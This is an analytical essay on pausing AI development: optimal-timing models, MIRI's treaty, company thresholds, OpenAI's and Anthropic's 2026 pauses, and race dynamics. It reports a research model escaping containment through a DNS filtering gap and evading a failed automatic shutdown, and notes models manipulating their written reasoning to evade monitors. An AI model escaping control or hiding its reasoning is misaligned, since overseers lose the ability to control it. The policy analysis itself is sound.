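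But this result depends on a step being equally dangerous at any speed. That seems doubtful, because faster development leaves researchers less time to learn from each generation of models. Gan accepts that a faster catch-up could add risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

The policy of learning first avoids most of the jump because, unlike a pause that simply expires, it limits capability research after the pause as well as during it. The laboratory gets only as much computing power for capability research as it would have had a year earlier, and the rest goes to safety research or customers.

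Such a limit works for computing power but not for ideas. The AI Futures Project notes that during a pause, companies could still generate training data for later use, and their employees would still find ways to run models more efficiently. Safety research also produces ideas that advance capabilities. But when Gan assumed that a fifth of the computing power for safety research had this effect, a pause still reduced the risk by 49 percentage points, compared with 55 without it. A longer pause gives people more time to develop such ideas, so it needs to end more gradually.

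### What delay costs

Bostrom argues that people should compare developing superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Then launching superintelligence now, instead of never, increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

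Few supporters of a halt want to wait forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's simplest model, safety work reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ – *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Until then, another year of safety work saves more life than the year's deaths take away. The formula gives these waiting times:

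| Risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because researchers soon finish if it goes very fast, and there is little point in waiting for them if it is hopelessly slow.

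Bostrom presents this mainly as a case for moving quickly, but it supports a substantial pause for someone who thinks the risk is high. At Gan's fitted productivity, each year of safety research removes about 64% of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 75%, the optimal wait under Bostrom's formula is about 3.4 years, which brings the risk down to 2.3%. That is much longer than the 12-month pause in Gan's scenario.

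The formula also exaggerates the deaths caused by a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, at every age. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. A one-year pause would therefore save more of the people now alive than it would lose if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Even this threshold assumes, very optimistically, that superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death that year.

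By this standard, Gan's 12-month pause is easily worth it at the fitted productivity of safety research, even if the risk is only 5%, since it lowers that risk by about three percentage points. If safety research were a tenth as productive and the risk were 10%, the pause would lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, and the lives saved and lost would be roughly equal. The comparison assumes that any loss of control would kill everyone. If many people would survive, the pause would have to lower the risk by more to be worth the delay.

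Waiting would also harm some people more than others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while young and healthy people have less reason to hurry. Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful for everyone, and Bostrom thinks a delay of as much as 50 years might make sense if an effective treatment for ageing were already on its way.

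In *Full speed ahead*, the AI risk scholar Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. In the forum version of the paper, he explains that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at reducing the risk to humanity's survival, and left it out for length. He also wrote, in reply to a reader, that he would not argue that the view he analysed is the correct one.

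Counting future generations makes extinction far worse, which justifies longer delays, but not waiting until the risk is zero, because other threats to humanity continue in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk from AI against these other threats and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

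These calculations assume that a pause ends when it should, but Bostrom worries that it might not. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, they may keep postponing the launch, and a short pause could become a permanent ban that nobody chose. For this reason, among others, Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, because competition would eventually end it. However, competition could also end the pause before the safety work was finished.

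## What would be stopped: full halts, conditional pauses and slower development

Whether a pause ends too soon or drags on depends on the rule for ending it. The proposals and pauses of 2025 and 2026 had very different rules. They also differed in what they stopped and in how much safety research could go on meanwhile:

| Design | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs everywhere, and research that makes general AI more capable | Use of existing models, narrow AI, safety research on existing and small models | Lasting evidence that people know how to align superintelligence |
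| A company's threshold | Work on a model that may be dangerous, or its release | Work on other models | Safeguards that the company considers good enough |
| OpenAI's August pause | One stage of training for its newest models | Smaller training runs, some tests, public products | Better monitoring and isolation |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and tool use for its strongest models | Public products | Repairs that have survived attempts to defeat them |
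| A waiting period | Use of a new model to build its successor | Everything else, including safety research with the new model | A set number of days |
| An agreed capability limit | Models above the limit | Models below it | Evidence of adequate safeguards |

### A worldwide halt

MIRI's draft treaty goes furthest. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The draft counts this in operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication:

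- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.

The upper limit is below the amount of computation used to train some models that anyone could download in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. People could still use existing models, and companies could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as driving cars.

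A limit on training would not stop capabilities from improving for long. Better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in five years would achieve what takes 243 times as many today. After about 4.2 years, the gain would be about a hundredfold, so a run of 10²² operations, which needs no permission, would match a run at today's upper limit. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits and monitoring smaller groups of chips, eventually including home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

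This is the main reason the draft also restricts research. A second reason is that progress sometimes comes in leaps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such leap could undermine the treaty with little warning. The drafters also worry that somebody might develop a completely different kind of AI that needs far less computing power, so that limits on training would barely affect it.

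The restrictions cover research that would make general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. In medium-sized training runs, developers could use only methods the coalition had approved. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research.

Much safety research could continue under these rules. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, for example, AI agents corrected faults by training a small model for half an hour on one chip. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ in that time, thousands of times fewer than the level at which developers need approval. Methods such as RLHF are harder to classify because they make a model both safer and more useful. Officials would have to decide whether to treat them as safety or capability research, and a strict decision could stop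 useful safety work.

The draft, which dates from November 2025, also needs updating for the AI of 2026. It aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research. The drafters write that if models can already do much of that research, governments have to control how people use them as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive checks. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. The draft's research ban would outlaw using existing models this way, but its checks focus on training.

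### How a halt could end

The drafters want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They leave the exact conditions for ending it open but suggest several. Alignment researchers would need a record of success over many years, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse. Development would then resume cautiously in a project that the whole world could monitor. World leaders could add other conditions, such as ones about unemployment or the concentration of power.

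The drafters accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want a treaty that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments that had prepared for a long halt could still end it early.

Carlsmith distinguishes between "red-lighting", forbidding further progress, and "green-lighting", approving the next step once developers have shown it is safe enough. The MIRI draft is mostly red-lighting. The coalition could change the training limits later, but the draft's conditions are for lifting the entire halt, and meeting them could take decades.

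Carlsmith thinks a good treaty should include green-lighting from the start, partly because a ban would be hard to sustain for decades. A new government might withdraw, for example, or researchers might keep improving algorithms in secret. Since a ban would probably provide only limited time, he thinks people should use it to do alignment research on real AI systems, with AI's help, and be able to approve new systems when the research succeeds. He also expects governments to be more willing to join a treaty that allows for further development.

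But green-lighting is harder to organise. Inspectors would have to find out whether anyone is training a large model, as they would under a ban, and also judge whether each new model will be safe, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the inspectors come from several countries, they may need to see algorithms and other secrets that companies and governments want to protect. Carlsmith worries that this would make countries less willing to take part and concentrate AI development in fewer hands.

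A halt also raises the question of how safe AI must be before development resumes. Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof or near-total consensus, because people face other threats to their survival while they wait. He puts those threats at roughly 0.1% a year and supposes that a safe superintelligence could eliminate them. On these assumptions, another year of waiting makes humanity safer only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. At a 20% risk, another year removes two percentage points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 1%, another year removes only 0.1 points, and the halt should end. MIRI's conditions could keep the halt going well beyond that point, although governments would have trouble telling a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

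### What companies have promised

Companies have made conditional promises of their own. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how these usually work: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it must delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. The models of 2024 were not yet capable enough to pose serious risks, so the aim was to prepare for those risks without slowing AI down unnecessarily.

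Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that conditional commitments were a better route to a pause than a general demand to stop. They apply only when a model has abilities that could do real harm, so people can see the reason for them. Hubinger also thought it made sense to persuade laboratories first, because if most companies adopted safety standards and a few ignored them, governments would know what to require of the rest.

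OpenAI acted on one of these thresholds in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. It paused some of the work and slowed the model's development, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous, so in this case the burden of proof was on the developer, as supporters of a halt want.

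The delay was short, however. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had already launched Astra and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because of heavy use. A threshold of this kind can work as intended and still cause only a brief delay, because the company itself decides when its safeguards are good enough to proceed.

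Conditions on a model's release also do nothing about incidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since put more of its conditions on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Ideally, these documents would be "safety cases", complete, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI required one review before staff could start using a research model and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

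Carlsmith would go further and make it illegal to build a dangerous new system unless a neutral third party certified that it met clear safety standards. Carlsmith considers this a natural use of national law, because companies expose everyone to the risk and competition makes it hard for them to hold back voluntarily. Such a law would require vastly more of companies than current law does.

### OpenAI's two pauses

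On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down more broadly. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as the reasons. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Some of the work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI did not answer journalists who asked when the slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

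OpenAI spent much of the pause on monitoring and on securing the environments in which it trains and tests models. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a new monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI required this monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools during reinforcement learning or tests. It needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Meanwhile, researchers did smaller training runs to observe how the models behaved and check the new safeguards.

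The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would affect later models, while the next one would still arrive soon. Some people online doubted that safety was the real reason. They pointed out that outsiders can't tell a pause for safety from a pause because training has gone badly.

On 6 September, between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The essay did not announce a new pause. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026), Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety requirements backed by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

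Pachocki was particularly worried about monitoring, because OpenAI's newer models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and at solving problems without it. If this continues, OpenAI will need another way to check its models before it can safely make them more capable.

Two weeks later, the new safeguards partly failed. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. It found and used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*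 (2026).

This time OpenAI stopped more of its work. It suspended training and testing of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. ChatGPT and its other public services were unaffected. Before resuming, OpenAI planned to confirm that its repairs worked and to have testers try to defeat them.

OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned a new one with more alignment measures. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, notes that the old run had already penalised the model for this kind of escape. So the failure was one of both alignment and security. The company warned that it might need further pauses.

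The second pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. It dealt with the shutdown, which had failed even though the alarm produced by the August pause had worked. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now gives models no live internet access during frontier training, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These improvements came within weeks, but most of them make it safer to run the models OpenAI already has. They do much less to show whether a considerably more capable model would have good aims, which takes longer to study. A pause that lasts only until a company has repaired its test environment can therefore end before researchers know how to align the next model.

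The Beijing newspaper reports that Anthropic responded to its incidents by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and pausing non-essential training. If those engineers stay on these teams, their move could improve safety more than a short pause, because their work would continue after training resumes.

### Slower development

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps to make sure companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators access similar to its employees', as bank supervisors sometimes have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.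 Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei outlined a law to put this into practice. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The law would also set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

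Amodei does not want to ban every use of AI in AI research. Companies have long used models for mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data, whereas full recursive self-improvement would involve no people. Amodei suggests drawing a line between the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

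The company could still use the new model for safety research from the first day. This would give safety researchers a head start, which matters because automation otherwise tends to speed up safety and capabilities research together. Evaluators would also have some time to find problems before the model helped build anything stronger.

A waiting period slows development by less than its full length because researchers continue to work with the previous model. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a new model makes them 1.5 times as fast as the old one did. In a 60-day wait they do work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so the wait costs them 20 days. In general:

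delay per model = length of the wait × (1 – 1/speed-up)

If the new model made researchers three times as fast, the same wait would delay their work by 40 days. A waiting period therefore slows development most when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is also when recursive self-improvement is most dangerous.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It planned to use the delay mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training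 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much each step would delay two milestones. The first is AI that fully automates AI research by matching the best human researchers. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

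| Step | Delay until AI research is automated | Delay until nearly all white-collar work is automated |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. The delay is so short because most of the work that leads to a stronger model continues during the postponement. Anthropic's researchers can still improve their methods and develop the models they already have.

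All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and those for waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. The estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. The 14-day estimate assumes Anthropic keeps its promise throughout the period of rapid progress, although the company has described it only as an experiment.

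The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei's approach relies more on judging whether a company's safety measures have kept up with a model's capabilities. Lifland thinks the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but expects disputes about when to use it because the science of risk assessment is immature. A cap would avoid some of these disputes, since inspectors can measure how much computing power a company uses without agreeing on how dangerous its models are. But it would also slow research that poses little danger, and become less effective as algorithms improved.

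### Agreed limits on capability

In October, OpenAI promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to publish concrete proposals for pacing. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a laboratory could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

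This combines red-lighting with green-lighting, since each limit forbids further progress until somebody approves the next step. It depends on a measure of capability that laboratories can agree on. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which is calculated from a model's pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^(loss)

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. If the model always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. A better model gives the correct word a higher probability, so its perplexity is lower. The measure is attractive because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve, and developers can calculate it without building a new test for each capability.

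Kaplan objects that this measure misses what models learn through reinforcement learning, and also thinks it is easy to game. For example, a company might stay within a limit by training its model to predict the test texts badly while leaving its other abilities intact.

Kaplan's third objection is that such a limit would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be a more dangerous way to make models capable. If they could not improve a model's predictions any further, they could still train it to pursue goals over long periods, the kind of training that worries Hubinger most.

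A company could get round MIRI's limit on training operations by using better algorithms, which a limit on perplexity would partly detect. Moving operations from pretraining to reinforcement learning would not work, because both count towards the total. Using both limits would be harder to evade than using either alone, though neither measures whether a model is safe. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate on the idea.

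### Whether slowing down is enough

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver needs to stop. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström understood him to be proposing to slow down to about 50. After the second essay, Häggström decided that 85 would have described the proposal better.

Häggström supports this with a calculation. Suppose there are six more generations of Anthropic's models before the company can no longer stop its AI from taking control. If each generation is delayed by 14 days and no progress happens during the delays, people gain 84 days. He considers both assumptions optimistic. If researchers kept working with the previous model, and each new one made them 1.5 times as fast, the six delays would gain only 28 days. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of four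 weeks for its second milestone.

Longer waits would not satisfy either critic. Even the 60-to-90-day wait delays the milestones by no more than about five months, but Lifland wants a delay of many years. Still, Lifland supports waiting periods and sees some value in the 14-day experiment because it lets a company practise. If Anthropic can keep a new model out of capability research for two weeks, it will know more about how to do so for a year.

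Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His critics Häggström and Lifland compare those six weeks with the time needed to learn how to align superintelligence. Both views can be right, because the longest delay a company can manage by itself may still be far too short to make AI safe.

Apart from his concerns about competition, Amodei objects to a full stop because he thinks developers can make the risks very small through careful choices, so a halt would sacrifice great benefits to avoid a danger that companies can manage. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence.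 A few months of better testing and security could be worth more than years of delay if Amodei is right, but small delays mostly postpone the same danger if Mowshowitz is.

A long halt could also do harm. The MIRI drafters admit that governments could abuse the powers needed to track chips and watch researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. Carlsmith also worries that a halt could concentrate power, and thinks that in some circumstances this could outweigh the gain in safety. Carlsmith still supports building the means to stop, and expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least several years.

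A position between Amodei's and MIRI's is that governments could slow development now, prepare to halt it, and publish in advance what evidence would trigger a halt and what evidence would end it. Outsiders could check whether these published conditions had been met more easily than whether Anthropic had kept Amodei's promise to stop if its beliefs about safety changed.

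## Stopping when others may not

Published conditions for a halt bind only the governments and companies that accept them. Premise 4 of the argument for a halt is that governments can enforce one and that it would do less harm than it prevents. The most common objection is that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued.

### The argument from rivals

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, makes this argument about China. At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart in September 2026, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Amodei also fears that authoritarian states would get powerful AI if careful developers held back.

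Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the argument, set out four assumptions behind it. Somebody can soon build AI that matches the best humans at all mental work. Whoever controls such AI can dominate every other country. A country's security depends on who gets that power. And at least one rival is racing for it, or soon will be. They then rank the outcomes for a country, as in the middle column of this table. The right-hand column uses invented numbers to show what changes if racing is also dangerous for the country that races:

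| What happens | Value to your country if racing is fairly safe | Value if racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Only your country races | 4 | 2 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

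Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing increases several risks that winning does not remove. An AI with the wrong aims could seize control from the country that built it. A rival that expects the winner to dominate everyone has a reason to attack before anyone wins. Rapid change could break one institution after another until society collapses. Competition could also lead people to hand over more and more power to AI that follows its instructions.

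If these dangers are large enough, the values are closer to those in the right-hand column. Racing is then the better choice only if the other country races, so each government's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and if it couldn't, coming second would be less terrible. They recommend cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

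This reply works only if governments believe that racing is dangerous even for the winner. Bessent's remark implies that nothing is worse than losing the race. But a week later, Axios reported that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China in talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). Openness to talks is far short of agreeing to a pause, but it suggests that fear of losing has not ruled out cooperation.

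### How quickly a rival would catch up

A country that stops alone keeps its lead for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a rival, where the rival progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, the rival has less and less to copy as it catches up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival is 30 points behind the leader on some scale of capability and gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from copying. At that rate, it is six months behind. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, about 13% in this example. If the leader halts, the rival closes half the gap in just under four months, but by then it is gaining only 3 points a month. It needs about 12 months to catch up completely.

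Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which a rival is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader halts. Gan calculates that, for both figures to be true, the rival must get about 81% of its initial progress by copying. Nobody has measured this share. If Chinese companies rely more on their own research than this, a halt by the United States would give them the lead sooner.

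The leader can also stay ahead without racing. In Gan's scenario, if the leader devotes about 0.9% of its computing power to capability research, instead of the usual half, the rival never overtakes it. At 0.5%, the rival overtakes it after about 20 months. But even a leader that is never overtaken loses much of its lead and has less time to react if something goes wrong.

If a rival keeps racing, slowing the leader with a monthly risk ceiling or a waiting period for new models lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance. Both rules delay the leader most near the end of the race, when the rival can catch up by building a system that is very capable but less safe. Gan assumes that the rival gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate.

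The size of the AI gap between the United States and China is uncertain. *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biodefence, discussed it in July after the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its model Kimi K3. One commentator thought China had closed the six-to-nine-month gap that American laboratories had assumed for two years. *Five Things* described the gap as closing but not yet closed, and cited a UK AI Security Institute finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind.

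A company that stops alone has less time before rivals catch up than a country does, because its nearest rivals are American companies with similar computing power. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A national law that stopped all American companies together would leave only foreign rivals.

### Why agreements weaken

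Two countries that agree to pause AI development can pause for longer than one country acting alone. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leading country alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and is only slightly lower, at 27%, if both pause for that long. The leading country cannot pause alone for longer than 12 months without being overtaken, but if both countries pause for 24 months, the chance falls to 7%.

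These low figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI defensively. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it too is finished, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%. A pause that lets one country finish safely therefore helps little if the other can still cause a catastrophe afterwards.

Gan wrote the paper partly to test the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in places that inspectors can check.

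Either country could still restart its programme in secret. The other would have to discover this and respond before being overtaken, and it has less time to do so the longer the pause lasts. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. At the start of the pause, the rival would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. If inspectors take ten months to discover a secret programme, they would be in time for one that starts when the pause begins, but too late for one that starts a year into it.

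As algorithms improve, the same training run needs fewer chips, which a country could hide more easily. At the rate of improvement that the MIRI drafters estimate, a run that takes 9,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years.

Gan calculates how long each country would have good reason to keep the agreement:

1. Each country values a joint pause at 2.5 and a race at 1.0. A secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2.
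2. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32% chance of discovering it in time, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
3. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspections. At the price Gan assumes, this buys a discovery rate of 0.056 a month, or one discovery every 18 months on average.
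4. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme.
5. The rival's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to prevent cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

Other assumptions give different dates:

| Change to the example | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
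|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Rival matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

All of these are much shorter than Plan A's five-year pause. But Gan says that no evidence guides the model's assumptions about how much the countries value survival and control, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also counts a country as having lost once a rival overtakes its frozen AI. In Gan's scenario, a rival that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6, so cheating would gain the rival little if only finishing first mattered.

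The example is optimistic in other ways. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Catching nine cheats in ten would take about six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspections might expose military secrets, which some scholars believe is why arms control agreements are rare.

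The general result is more reliable than the dates. As computing power and algorithms improve, a fixed set of inspections gives less protection each year. A treaty that also limited the production of AI chips would slow this decline. Cheaper ways to verify what chips are doing would help too, which is a reason to develop them before anyone needs them.

Fear of losing control could deter countries from breaking a treaty, which would reduce the need for inspections. Gan assumes that a country advancing alone faces a 20% chance of catastrophe. By the same formula, if that chance were above 34%, a country would not benefit from cheating even if there were no inspections. The difficulty of alignment therefore affects whether a treaty can hold as well as whether the world needs one, but the deterrent depends on how dangerous governments believe AI to be.

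### The dispute over stopping alone

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander attacked a strategy he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, its supporters believe that companies worried about alignment must stop even if others keep racing, that countries should do the same, and that worried employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's reasoning and replies to it.

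Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A, using the name more broadly than the AI Futures Project does. He thinks a pause probably won't happen, so he also wants to prepare for Plan C, in which careful companies stay ahead until they are close to superintelligence, use their lead to do safety research, and release their AI just before the others catch up.

A global pause requires public concern, well-informed politicians and technology for verifying an agreement, while Plan C requires people who take alignment seriously to run the leading companies. Alexander argues that a careful company that stops now gives up its place in Plan C, does little to bring about a global pause and may even make one less likely.

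The strength of this argument depends on how likely Plan C is to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is then 54%. If the careful companies stop and this lowers Plan C's chance of working to 40%, they need to raise the chance of a pause to 28% to make up for it. But if Plan C has only a 5% chance of working and their stopping lowers this to 4%, they need to raise the chance of a pause only to about 11%.

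Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well not happen and that the world should prepare for both outcomes. But not every person or organisation has to prepare for both, he argues, since some can work on a pause while others work on alignment. He thinks most of the actions in dispute help both plans, though by different amounts. An extreme campaign for unilateral stops could damage Plan C, but he expects a reasonable one to help it on balance, though he is unsure. His basic objection is that people who are building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

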